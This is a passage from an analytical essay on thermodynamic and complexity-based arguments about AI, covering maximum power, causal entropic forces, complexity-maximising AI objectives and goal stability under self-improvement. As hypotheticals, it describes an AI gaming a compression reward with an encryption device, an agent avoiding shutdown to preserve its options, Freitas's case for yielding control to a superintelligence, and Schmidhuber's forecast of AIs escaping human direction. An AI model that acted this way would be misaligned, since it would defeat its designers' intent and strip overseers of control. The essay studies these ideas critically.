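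They illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three positions in a row, separated by barriers of height E. The energy of the left position and the height of its barrier rise and fall together, so the climb back to the middle is always the same height from either side. But a jump to the left becomes easier whenever the left barrier dips. If E is 10 kT, a left jump when that barrier is lowest is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as a right jump. It also releases 5 kT more heat, as the formula predicts. Averaged over a full cycle, left jumps are about 27 times as likely.

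The example works because the researchers designed it so that the two return probabilities are equal. In general they can differ enormously, as they do for futures A and B above, where the difference more than cancels the extra 90 kT of heat. In the simplest case, a single path, the Crooks relation implies that raising the heat while holding the return probability fixed amounts to assuming that the path has become more likely. Nobody can calculate the return probabilities for a cell, let alone a civilisation. Perunov and colleagues admit that this would require knowing the rate of every possible transition, and that anyone who knew those rates could simulate the system instead.

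High dissipation doesn't guarantee change either. A system that repeatedly cycles through the same states can release a lot of heat, but Ψ and Φ then rise together and cancel out. A system can also lose the ability to absorb work, as a wine glass does when it resonates with a loud note and shatters.

The formula also applies only to a system with surroundings at a steady temperature and an outside source of work. The Earth roughly meets these conditions, because it receives sunlight and sheds heat into cold space. The universe as a whole has no outside, so the formula cannot show which outcomes are likely for it. Even for planets, dissipation is a poor guide to whether a planet has life. Mercury has none, yet it intercepts about as much sunlight as the Earth and turns more of it into heat.

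### Black holes and the best reply

Entropy is also the wrong measure for anyone who hopes that the universe favours minds. Black holes account for nearly all the entropy in the observable universe, apart from the entropy that physicists assign to the cosmic horizon. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If a civilisation instead converted the Sun's whole mass into heat and released it into today's 3 K background, it would produce about 4 × 10⁶⁹ k, which is 24 million times smaller. A black hole's entropy also grows with the square of its mass, so merging two equal black holes nearly doubles their total entropy. If high entropy made a future likely, the most likely future would be one in which matter fell into black holes, and intelligence would have almost no effect on the total.

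A defender can reply that the argument covers only states that matter can reach. Large barriers keep the Earth's matter out of black holes, and living things may be the quickest of the routes that are open. The history of life gives this some support. *Beyond fatalism* (Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024) cites an account in which life first used geochemical energy, then sunlight, oxygen, flesh and finally fire, becoming more complex at each step. A defender can also drop the Crooks relation and appeal to competition, since whatever captures more usable energy can grow at the expense of its rivals.

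This last idea, known as the maximum power principle, is older than e/acc. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection favours organisms that are best at capturing available energy and using it to preserve themselves. He did not claim to derive this from thermodynamics, because he held that its laws rule some things out without determining what does happen. The ecologist Howard Odum later extended the principle to ecosystems and economies. He wanted to call it a fourth law of thermodynamics, but its standing is still disputed.

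Maximum power is also different from maximum dissipation, as a battery shows. Suppose a battery with voltage V and internal resistance r drives a motor, and a fraction η of the energy reaches the motor. The useful power is

P = (V²/r) η(1 − η),

which is greatest when η is one half. If someone short-circuits the battery, it burns through its energy twice as fast as it does at that point, and the motor gets nothing. A system that maximised useful power would therefore waste a good deal of energy, but would avoid wasting it as fast as possible. Neither policy refers to complexity.

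Merlo and Barandiaran, writing about climate change rather than AI, reject what they call "accelerationist fatalism", the belief that some law forces energy use ever upwards. They argue that maximum power and maximum entropy production describe the best state available under given constraints, not endless growth. They discuss an example from Rod Swenson, who proposed that nature always produces entropy in the fastest way available. In winter, heat leaks slowly through the walls of a house but rushes out through an open window. They point out that the temperature difference does not open the window, and that people build houses to keep heat in. Cells similarly store energy for later use.

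Likewise, whether energy flows into ever larger autonomous AI systems depends on which "windows" people open, which the size of the energy supply doesn't determine. The competitive version of the reply is more promising than the thermodynamic one, but it is a claim about selection, so it would need evidence about how AI systems compete and what helps them win. Even a race for energy need not produce complexity maximisers, because an AI that makes paperclips can capture energy too.

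### From "favoured" to "should"

Even if the prediction were right, it would not follow that people should help it come true. They would still have to decide whether they want the outcome, unless it is inevitable, in which case it doesn't need their help. One reader replied to the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body would benefit other living things.

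The post does give a better reason for growth. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and a civilisation that stands still may not survive, so anyone who values life and intelligence should want them to spread. But this reason depends on valuing life and intelligence, not on thermodynamics, so it doesn't support growth that would destroy what people value. The post tries to rule out such growth by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, but the Crooks relation does not distinguish a conscious system from an unconscious one that releases the same heat.

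### A restatement from 2026

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, revive the thermodynamic case and add a limit to it. They call the growth and "complexification" of systems "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". Open systems, they write, evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, and trying to stop this in the case of AI would contradict the nature of life. However, every joule that a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed only so much. They write the planet's total rate of heat production as

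E_total = E_base − E_opt(x) + E_AI(x).

Here x is the ratio of AI-managed to human-managed production capacity. E_base is today's rate, E_opt is the waste that AI removes and E_AI is the heat from the AI itself. Better routes for cargo ships, for example, might save far more energy in fuel than the computing uses. E_opt is larger than E_AI when x is low, but smaller when x is high. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the total might exceed the planet's limit when x is about 10, but this figure is an illustration, not an estimate from data.

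They then sketch four paths. Without AI, heat production grows with the economy until it passes the limit. On a "centrist" path, society uses the savings for more computing, and heat production returns to roughly today's level. On an "environmentalist" path, society keeps much of the savings, and heat production stays permanently below today's level. On an "accelerationist" path, society expands computing until heat production is just below the limit.

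The environmentalist path contradicts the supposed imperative, because no society could choose to dissipate less and stay there if open systems had to maximise dissipation. The paper also does not derive the imperative. It cites the general tendency of living things to use more energy, which is the same evidence the e/acc argument rests on. The limit is real but distant, at least for the planet as a whole. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so human use would have to grow about sixtyfold to reach 1 per cent of that.

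### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose a different link between entropy and intelligence. Instead of the entropy of a system's present state, they consider the entropy of the paths it might follow from that state over a time τ:

S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X),

where the integral covers every path that starts at X. The value is high when many different futures are about equally likely. They then define a force that points towards states with more diverse futures:

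F = T_c ∇S_c,

where the gradient ∇S_c gives the direction in which S_c rises fastest, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strong the force is. The force vanishes if the system is deterministic, if τ shrinks to zero, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere.

They applied this force in four simulations. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls. In another, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From the upright position, the pole could easily move to any other angle.

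The other two simulations imitate tests that researchers give to animals. In the tool-use puzzle, the disc representing the animal was too large to enter a tube with a small disc stuck inside. It knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments had to pull on both ends of a string at about the same time to bring an object within reach. A separate force acted on each disc, but the discs lined up and pulled together. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's ordinary energies and τ was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

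From this, Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior". Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* turns the idea into a conjecture that intelligent behaviour in general comes from an agent's effort to keep its future freedom of action, and an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, told Inside Science that the paper was provocative and "not science as usual".

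The researchers added this force to the simulations themselves, so the simulations do not show that it acts on ordinary matter, and a real pole hanging from a cart stays down. They suggest that a real agent would have to estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. The force is therefore a rule for choosing actions that somebody could build into an AI, not a law that every AI obeys. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses the same idea to model groups of animals and treats it as an assumption about an observer's ignorance: an observer who has no idea which path an agent will take should give every path equal probability.

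Canessa, a physicist in Trieste, also published *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), which calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises a more damaging objection, arguing that the formula gives no force in the simplest cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to go left or right. Each toss adds one bit of path entropy, so ten steps give ten bits wherever the walk begins. Since the entropy is the same for every starting point, it doesn't rise in any direction, and the formula gives no force. Kappen proves the same for any system that moves in discrete time steps with random noise of the same strength everywhere, and he classifies the published examples as systems of this kind.

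Walls that absorbed the particle could change the result, but the simulated collisions were elastic. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite. It can be measured relative to a reference motion instead, but the 2013 paper does not specify one. Kappen accepts that the formula might still explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, because an observer who cannot see every part of a system gets a different path entropy. He does not think this lets the formula explain the particle in the box or the cart and pole. If he is right, the published formula doesn't explain half of the behaviour in the videos, though that behaviour may be real.

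### Keeping options open and building complexity

Even if the formula worked perfectly, an agent that followed it would maximise the number of futures open to it rather than complexity. The particle in the box, for example, moves to the centre and builds nothing. Given bricks that could become a house, a bridge or a wall, such an agent would build the house only if living in it left more futures open than keeping the bricks. A complexity maximiser would build for the sake of the structure and accept the loss of the other options.

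Path entropy, taken literally, also increases with noise. In Kappen's calculation, each step contributes an amount of entropy that depends only on the strength of the noise, and doubling the typical size of a random kick in one direction adds one bit per step. If some places are noisier than others, the force pulls towards the noisiest, so an agent driven by this force might seek out randomness much as a Kolmogorov complexity maximiser would.

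A more sensible version would count only futures the agent could bring about deliberately. Such an agent would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both preserve its choices. It could do this without caring about complexity, so the idea is more relevant to whether AI systems would seek autonomy than to what they would do with it.

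## Proposals for AI that maximises complexity or negentropy

Even if physics does not push AI systems towards complexity, people could still build one with complexity or negentropy as its final goal. Several writers have proposed something like this, often as a theory of ethics or of curiosity. None of their proposals is precise enough to program, but most are clear enough to work out what a very capable AI would do if it took the goal literally and looked for the easiest way to score well.

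### Thermoethics

In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald published an "energetic imperative", the rule that people should use energy rather than waste it. Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics* cites him as an early source for thermoethics, a family of views whose central rule is to make the most of free energy and avoid unnecessary waste and disorder. This rule doesn't give an AI a goal, because what counts as waste depends on what the energy is for. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would count the energy used by a hospital as waste. An AI that already had a goal would probably follow Ostwald's rule anyway, as a means to that goal.

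In *Xenology* (1979), Robert Freitas was writing about first contact with aliens and wanted rules that any intelligent species could work out in advance. His Principal Thermoethic is that living beings should always act to minimise the total entropy of the universe or, as he also puts it, maximise its total negentropy. He concludes that beings of equal negentropy have equal rights, and that more negentropic beings have greater rights and deeper responsibilities.

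He then gives three rules in strict order of priority: do not destroy; preserve, if this destroys nothing; and create, if this does no harm and the creation can last. He derives narrower rules from these. A species is presumed to have a right to the biosphere it lives in, and it may defend itself if the defence destroys less negentropy than it saves. But each species should help beings of higher negentropy than itself to develop. It should even submit willingly to what a more negentropic species does to it, provided that the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. If a superintelligent AI took the place of the aliens, this would be an argument for people to give up control.

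A literal negentropy maximiser would act differently from what Freitas had in mind. It could at best slow the universe's loss of negentropy. A resting adult turns about 100 joules of food energy into heat every second, which at room temperature uses up roughly 3.5 × 10²² bits of negentropy. Stars use up vastly more, so the AI would deal with them first, but it would have no reason to spare humans or other animals.

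The rule against destroying would prevent this only if the agent treated it as binding in its own right, and the protection would then come from the rule rather than the principle. Freitas holds that an act may reduce order in one place if it increases order overall, so an agent that always maximised total order would break the rule whenever doing so increased the total. A better defence is that he often uses "negentropy" to mean accumulated information and complexity, not the thermodynamic quantity. His principle then needs a measure of complexity, which he does not supply.

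### Organised complexity as a value

Vidal and Delahaye propose measuring organised complexity by Charles Bennett's logical depth, the time it takes to compute an object from its shortest description. They prefer it to measures based on energy because an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to make but isn't especially complex. They also note that the amount of computing people get from a unit of energy has doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s.

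Their ethics has three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever does either. The third covers contributions however indirect. A composer who writes a piece of music creates complexity, and someone who records it makes its loss less likely. Someone who founds a library for recordings contributes indirectly, as does someone who works for a government that funds libraries.

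The theory accounts for some common judgements. Burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred copies, because people could not easily rebuild what it contains. The same reasoning gives special importance to endangered species. Under this theory, works of art and scientific theories have value in themselves, and killing a person destroys a unique structure that took a long history to produce.

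But an AI would also need to know how to add up the complexity of different things. Suppose a world has three parts, such as countries. In world X, each part has a depth of 10. In world Y, two parts have a depth of 1 and the third has a depth of 40.

| What the AI maximises | World X | World Y | Preferred world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the depths | 30 | 42 | Y |
| The depth of the least complex part | 10 | 1 | X |
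| The depth of the most complex part | 10 | 40 | Y |
| The product of the depths | 1,000 | 40 | X |

Vidal and Delahaye list these four options and add a fifth, measuring the depth of the whole world at once, so that two identical books count for about as much as one. They do not choose between the five. An AI that maximised the most complex part of the world would put all its resources into one enormous computation and neglect the rest.

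The measure also gives high scores to things that few people value. One of their examples of great depth is the transaction record of the digital currency Bitcoin. To add a block to this record, computers must find a number that fits by trial and error, and the network now makes more than 10²³ attempts per block, or about every ten minutes. A human brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, on a common estimate of 10¹⁵ a second. So an AI that maximised depth might gain more from ten minutes of Bitcoin mining than from a painter's whole year. A painting's depth also comes from the evolution and culture that produced the painter, but those already exist, so one more painting adds little.

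In reply to objections, Vidal and Delahaye concede that no algorithm can compute logical depth exactly. They note that the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, yet scientists find uses for approximations to it. They argue that every ethical theory, including one based on happiness, has difficulty adding up value. They admit that a strict reading of their theory would make a genius worth more than an average person, but favour equal rights as the policy most compatible with democracy and social efficiency. They would prefer totalitarian societies if these were better at preserving and creating complexity, but they think democracies are better at both. Happiness matters in their theory because it helps people survive and build things.

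These replies are reasonable for people who apply the theory with ordinary judgement. But most of them depend on which means work best for humans, and a capable AI could find better ones. If miserable people produced more depth than happy ones, or if computers produced more than either, the AI would have no reason left to care about happiness.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's formula for building curious machines rewards learning rather than complexity itself. The New Atlantis (2009) listed his talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, as "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor".

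An agent has a history of observations, h, and a compressor, p, which is a program that stores the history in as few bits as it can. Write L(p, h) for the number of bits this takes, including the length of the compressor. After each observation the agent tries to improve its compressor, from p₀ to p₁. Its reward is the drop in compressed length:

r = L(p₀, h) − L(p₁, h).

Suppose that the agent has recorded 1,000 positions of a planet at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. It then discovers a law of motion that takes 500 bits to state and predicts the positions so closely that correcting each prediction takes only 5 bits. The record now takes 5,500 bits, and the reward is the 14,500 bits saved. Random noise gives no reward because no compressor can shorten it, and a tune the agent already knows by heart gives none because there is nothing more to learn. The reward comes only from patterns that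 are both new to the agent and learnable, which is close to how Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was in the audience. He recounts in MIRI's *AI Alignment* that Schmidhuber presented compression as the one goal an AI needs, because science and art both help people compress what they observe. Yudkowsky answered that the agent could score much higher by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key.

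A million ones, encrypted with a 256-bit key, look like a million random bits. Once the key appears, the agent can replace the stream with the key and a short set of instructions, perhaps 500 bits in total. The agent's reward is about 999,500 bits, almost 70 times as much as for the law of planetary motion, even though nobody has learned anything worth knowing. The device must pick the key itself, because an agent that already knew the key could compress the stream from the start.

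The formula partly defends against this trick because it compares the old and new compressors on the same history. If the old compressor has already learned to look for a key at the end of each stream, it can use the key at once, leaving no progress to reward. The trick would then stop earning reward after a few rounds. However, many compressors predict each observation from earlier ones, so they can't use a key that arrives at the end until they have stored it. For these compressors, the trick earns reward every time. A clever agent could also have the device invent a new type of code for each round.

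Schmidhuber has since described AIs that earn rewards by creating and solving problems they could not solve before. They cannot earn rewards by simple repetition. But the supply of new, pointless puzzles is endless, and an agent that makes its own puzzles can choose whichever kind gives the most reward for the least effort.

### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber doesn't expect advanced AI to stay under human direction. In his essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he forecasts that many curious AIs will invent their own goals and improve themselves until they reach the limits of computability and physics. He expects most of them to be more interested in space, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Self-replicating robot factories, starting in the asteroid belt, would transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand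 years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a talk that year in which he said that the expansion would begin this century and that humans could not follow.

He sees human civilisation as an important but not final step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. Some people may join the AIs by uploading their minds to computers, but he thinks competition would force those minds to change beyond recognition. He calls it a privilege to witness the start of this process.

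The Scientific American essay forecasts a huge variety of AIs whose goals partly conflict and quickly change. It does not predict that they will be complexity maximisers. Complexity would grow as a result of their competition, even if none of them aimed for it. The point about sunlight is a good reason for AIs with many different goals to seek resources in space, but not a reason to expect them to be curious or to escape human control in the first place. For those steps, Schmidhuber relies mainly on his own research on curious machines and on the long-run fall in the price of computing, which he says drops by a factor of ten every five years.

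He expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", which closely fits his reward formula. Under compression progress, an agent gets no reward from what it already understands, so its interest in people would last only while they could still teach it something. Even then, its curiosity would not guarantee that it cared about their welfare, just as a scientist fascinated by a species of beetle may still kill and pin most of the specimens.

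### Depth relative to human history

In 2014 Sebastian Benthall heard Bostrom speak at Berkeley and afterwards posted an idea on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He imagined a "supercontroller", a machine arbitrarily good at maximising whatever objective its programmers write down. He wanted an objective that would preserve human history and let it continue.

Let h be a description of humanity at present and u a description of the universe at some future time. D(u) is the logical depth of that future, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that has h as an extra input. Benthall proposed that the machine should maximise

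f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

He hoped this would favour futures that build on what people have done. To test it, suppose producing h takes 100 units of computing time. In future Q, civilisation continues for another 900 units, so D(q) is 1,000. A computer that already has h can start from there, so D(q/h) is 900 and the score is 0.9. In future R, the machine wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with crystals that carry out an unrelated computation of 1,000 units. Having h doesn't help, so D(r) and D(r/h) are both 1,000 and the score is 1.

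A score of 1 is about the highest possible, because a computer can always ignore h. Benthall argued at first that replacing people with a fast puzzle-solving machine would lower the score by raising D(u), but the replacement would also raise D(u/h) by the same amount. The formula therefore gives a higher score to the future he wanted to avoid.

Another reader worried about a world in which people survive as parts of a machine, passing symbols to one another to solve logic puzzles. Benthall replied that the depth of the solutions would depend little on humanity. He contrasted this with a "Montessori World", where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. The reader saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth at the level of physics.

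During the discussion, Benthall realised that he had the formula wrong. His first repair was (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u), but this gives Q a score of 1 and R a score of 1.1, so it still favours the crystals. His next idea was a difference, which he remarked was like the opposite of his original proposal. Benthall (2014), in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, adopts it:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

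Now Q scores 100 and R scores 0, which is the right order. However, Benthall had suggested in the earlier discussion, as a rough rule, that having h can save at most the time it took to produce h. If so, g can never exceed D(h), which is 100 in this example. Many other futures also reach that limit. If the machine stores a complete record of humanity in a vault and covers everything else with crystals that compute for 900 units, the depth is 1,000 without h and 900 with it, so the score is 100. If it freezes everything as it is now, the depth is 100 without h and almost nothing with it, so the score is again about 100. The revised formula therefore gives the machine a reason to keep a record of human history but no reason to let that history continue.

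Readers reached similar conclusions through different arguments. One suggested the machine could put people in stasis pods and then superheat the Moon. Benthall answered that heat raises entropy, not depth, so D(u) would stay close to D(h) while D(u/h) stayed low. But those values already put g near its maximum. He accepted that freezing humanity and growing a "fractal grey goo" around it was a more serious version of the objection, and that the mathematics needed a closer look.

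Someone else suggested that the machine would repeatedly scramble h with a hash function, which is easy to run but very hard to reverse, and fill the universe with the result. The result would be quicker to compute with h than without it, as the formula requires, but it would contain nothing recognisably human. Benthall objected that filling the universe with copies of a single result would limit its depth. Another reader replied that the machine could keep hashing. That reply may be unnecessary, since extra depth does not raise g once g has reached D(h).

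One reader asked why, if programmers could describe everything important about humanity in h, they should not just tell the machine never to let it cease to exist. Benthall replied that recording everything that might matter is easier than identifying what is essential, and that people could look for the valuable parts later. A critic objected that the programmers would need the description before they switched the machine on, and that knowing what to include is most of the original problem. Benthall hoped that AI would improve slowly enough for people to correct omissions. The critic doubted that they could detect the mistakes without a better description for comparison.

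Benthall described the proposal as work in progress and agreed that it needed a toy model and a proof. He claimed only that the objective would keep humanity in existence, not that it would produce a good world. Its only review came from forum readers, who found several serious problems in a short comment discussion.

### Keeping the future open

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has described a related idea, mostly in talks and interviews. He speaks of agents that play the longest possible game, which means holding off entropy for as long as they can. Cancer plays a short game because it grows at the expense of a body and dies with it. The body plays a longer game, and a civilisation that looks after its members and its planet could play an even longer one. On this view, far-sighted agents have a reason to cooperate because short-sighted ones destroy what they depend on.

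This is a plausible account of why cooperation is advantageous, but as an objective for an AI it depends on what counts as playing. If only duration matters, the best player uses almost no energy. A store of free energy that could keep ten billion people alive for a billion years, at 100 watts each, could run a one-watt device for 10²¹ years. Bach wants the players to do interesting things along the way, but then the objective has to define "interesting" and specify how much time to give up for it. The game also doesn't require any of the players to be human.

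A published proposal for "entropic boundary conditions" builds on causal entropic forces, the idea that intelligent systems act to keep many futures open. It describes a superintelligent AI that aims to build the most general and sophisticated explanations it can of what happens in the universe, and to choose the actions that bring the most information over the long term. The proposal concludes that such an AI should find living organisms intrinsically valuable, because they embody good solutions to many problems and an AI that kept them could avoid repeating the computation that found those solutions.

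That conclusion doesn't follow, because saving computation is only an instrumental reason. An AI that had recorded an organism's genome and behaviour in enough detail would have the solutions without needing the organism. It might also learn faster from experiments that harmed people than from leaving them alone. Kappen's objection to the published formula makes the foundation uncertain too. Even on the proposal's own account, a superintelligent AI would almost certainly replace the boundary conditions with its own. The hope is only that starting from them is more likely to produce a safe result than building an AI solely to benefit humans.

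The 2026 post *A Candidate Objective for Superintelligence* proposes "syntropy", which it defines as a commitment to preserve and extend the conditions under which better answers remain possible. A crystal is orderly but leads to nothing further, whereas an ecosystem keeps producing new relationships and adaptations, so only the ecosystem is syntropic. The argument is that a rational AI cannot be certain what ultimately matters. If it acts irreversibly on a mistaken goal, it can't recover, so it should keep the future open. The author offers four tests for any action:

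- whether it permanently eliminates possibilities
- whether it widens or narrows the range of minds able to judge what matters
- whether it preserves systems that can go on learning and adapting
- whether it leaves room to revise current beliefs.

The argument from uncertainty has some force, but only while the AI is unsure enough about which goal is right. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the right goal is A and a 40 per cent chance that it is B. If it commits to A now, it achieves 100 units of value if A is right and none if A is wrong, for an average of 60. If it waits until it is certain, it loses 10 units to the delay but achieves 90 whichever goal is right, so waiting is better. Once the AI is more than 90 per cent confident in A, committing is better, and the argument then favours giving up other options. On this reasoning, syntropy is an instrumental goal, although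 the post presents it as a final one. An AI that simply wanted paperclips would not be uncertain about what matters, so the argument would not apply to it.

The tests also have loopholes. An AI could widen the range of minds by creating trillions of new ones that all approved of its plans. *A Candidate Objective for Superintelligence* acknowledges that a capable system might reinterpret syntropy to suit itself, and that nobody knows how to measure open possibilities. The proposal has had even less scrutiny than Benthall's. LessWrong's automatic screening rejected the post, whose author is not an academic and used AI tools to help organise and express its ideas. The rejection is little guide to whether the argument is sound, but the idea has no record of surviving expert criticism.

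### What a short formula leaves out

Each of these proposals takes one feature of the things people value and has an AI maximise it. Music has depth, science compresses data, and healthy societies keep their options open, but each of these features can also occur without the thing people value. A person looking for examples of depth thinks first of symphonies because people like them, while an AI searching for the highest score has no such preference. According to MIRI, hard optimisation tends to end at an extreme that the designers never considered, because the AI searches a larger set of options than they can. Forbidding the first bad solution usually leads to a similar one that the new rule does not cover. For example, if programmers banned encryption devices, a compression-seeking AI could build machines that generated some other kind of puzzle.

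The philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of things that people value for their own sake. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that no one could write this list as a page of computer code. Many items on the list have good and bad versions that are hard to tell apart with a simple rule. Adding more terms to a formula may not solve this, especially if, as the physicist Max Tegmark has suggested, the things people care about lack exact physical definitions.

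Arbital grants that nobody can prove the claim without settling what makes anything valuable. Moral truth may be simple, but that would help a complexity maximiser only if complexity were the simple thing that mattered. One of Benthall's readers gave the example of someone who believes the best possible universe is full of very happy kittens. If that person is right, an AI following Benthall's formula would miss the best outcome, because it would build more complicated things instead.

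Benthall responds to the charge of oversimplification by arguing that his formula isn't really short, because it includes h, which could be the entire record of human history and so contain human values. This is true, but g measures only how much computing the record saves, so the parts that describe what people want count in the same way as the parts that describe their bones.

Vidal and Delahaye can fairly say that happiness would be no better a goal, since an AI told to maximise it might fill the universe with tiny contented minds. That defends complexity against other single values, but it is also a reason not to give a powerful AI any single value to maximise. Schmidhuber's picture avoids this danger because it contains many AIs with conflicting goals, none of which can remake the universe alone. But competition between them, rather than his formula, would then determine what survived.

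The most defensible version of these ideas treats complexity as one value among several. The ethics chapter of Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses thermodynamic values alongside evolutionary and developmental ones. A government could use a measure of organised complexity to help decide which species or archives to save first. It could set the measure aside whenever the results were absurd, but an AI with that measure as its final goal would have no reason to regard any result as absurd.

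## Whether a self-improving AI keeps its final goals

An AI that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its final goal. An AI that starts out maximising complexity might therefore adopt a different goal, and one built to make paperclips might come to pursue complexity. The end state of self-improving AI thus depends partly on whether and how final goals change as AI systems become more capable.

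In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) treats a changing goal as a point moving through the space of all possible goals. If G is an AI's final goal now and f(G) is its goal after the next round of self-improvement, a resting point is a goal for which f(G) = G. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting goals that lead to it.

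An AI's goals may have resting points, where they stop changing. If there are very many, an AI usually keeps the goal it begins with. If there is only one, every sufficiently intelligent AI ends up with the same goal. If there are none, goals go on changing forever. Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, also allows for a small number. Designers then could not choose an AI's lasting goal freely, but they could try to start it with a goal that would lead to a good one.

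He links the first case to the orthogonality thesis. Strictly, the thesis is not enough, because an AI might be able to have any goal at a given moment without keeping it for long. There also has to be a reason for the AI to keep the goal.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Stephen Omohundro supplied such a reason in 2008, and Bostrom developed it under the name of goal-content integrity. An agent that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by some standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. Write U for what the agent values now and V for the proposed replacement. The agent compares

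E[U | keep U] with E[U | switch to V],

where E is the expected value. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to produce a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it takes up protecting ecosystems instead. It will keep its goal. The switch might do enormous good by the standards of V, but V's standards appear on neither side of the comparison. A complexity maximiser that considered caring about human happiness would likewise ask only how much complexity a happiness maximiser would produce.

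The comparison can favour switching when other agents react to the change. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Under functional decision theory, a disputed account of rational choice, it might refuse, because there is less reason to blackmail an agent that never gives in. Bostrom adds that an agent might drop part of its goal if that part was unlikely to matter enough to justify the resources needed to store and process it.

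The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems are worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason was never a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by a more fundamental standard. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the argument is partly meant to show.

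The comparison also assumes that the agent has a settled goal. If its goals are vague or conflict with one another, there is no single U to use on both sides. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The agent must also be able to foresee changes to its goal. If a round of training shifts the goal as an unpredicted side effect, the agent never gets to decide whether to accept the shift.

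Finally, the agent must be able to check that its successor has the same goal. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the goal unnoticed, the goal has a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 rewrites.

### Proving that a successor is safe

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, deals with this by demanding proof. One part of the machine acts on the world while another searches for proofs about the machine itself. It starts from axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility function u, which is its goal in numerical form. It replaces its present code p with new code p′ only after proving that

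E[u | switch to p′ now] > E[u | keep p and continue searching].

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later, so p′ can improve on p and still fail the test. A change to u would have to pass the same test under the old u, so the design has goal-content integrity built in.

Requiring proof may mean that the machine hardly ever changes. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do in the real world, so a Gödel machine made from one might search forever without finding a rewrite it could accept. Practical self-editing agents test their changes instead, but testing can miss flaws that a proof would rule out.

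Even an agent that is good at proofs has trouble proving that a successor cleverer than itself will be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose agent A acts only when a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves that the action is safe. A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule but thinks faster. A can't predict each of B's actions, so it needs a general argument: B will act only when T proves the action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so B's actions will be safe.

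To use this argument, A needs T to prove, for every statement φ, that

□φ → φ,

where □φ means "T proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ for some statement, then T also proves φ itself. If T vouched for itself on every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "this unsafe action is safe". A consistent T can't do this.

A could trust a successor, B, that used a weaker formal system than its own, but B could then trust only a successor whose system was weaker still. If A began with n layers of extra axioms and each successor had one layer fewer, the chain would end after n successors. A could also check each of B's proofs line by line, but B could then act only as fast as A could read.

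An AI can still improve itself despite the obstacle, which rules out only one kind of certainty. People trust calculators without a proof that arithmetic is consistent, and an AI could accept a successor that was 99.9 per cent likely to be safe. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns, in the long run, to trust its own later judgements. But if an AI accepts a small risk at every step, errors can build up, which is the problem the Gödel machine was meant to avoid.

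None of this favours one goal over another. A Gödel machine would preserve a utility function based on logical depth just as it would one based on the number of paperclips.
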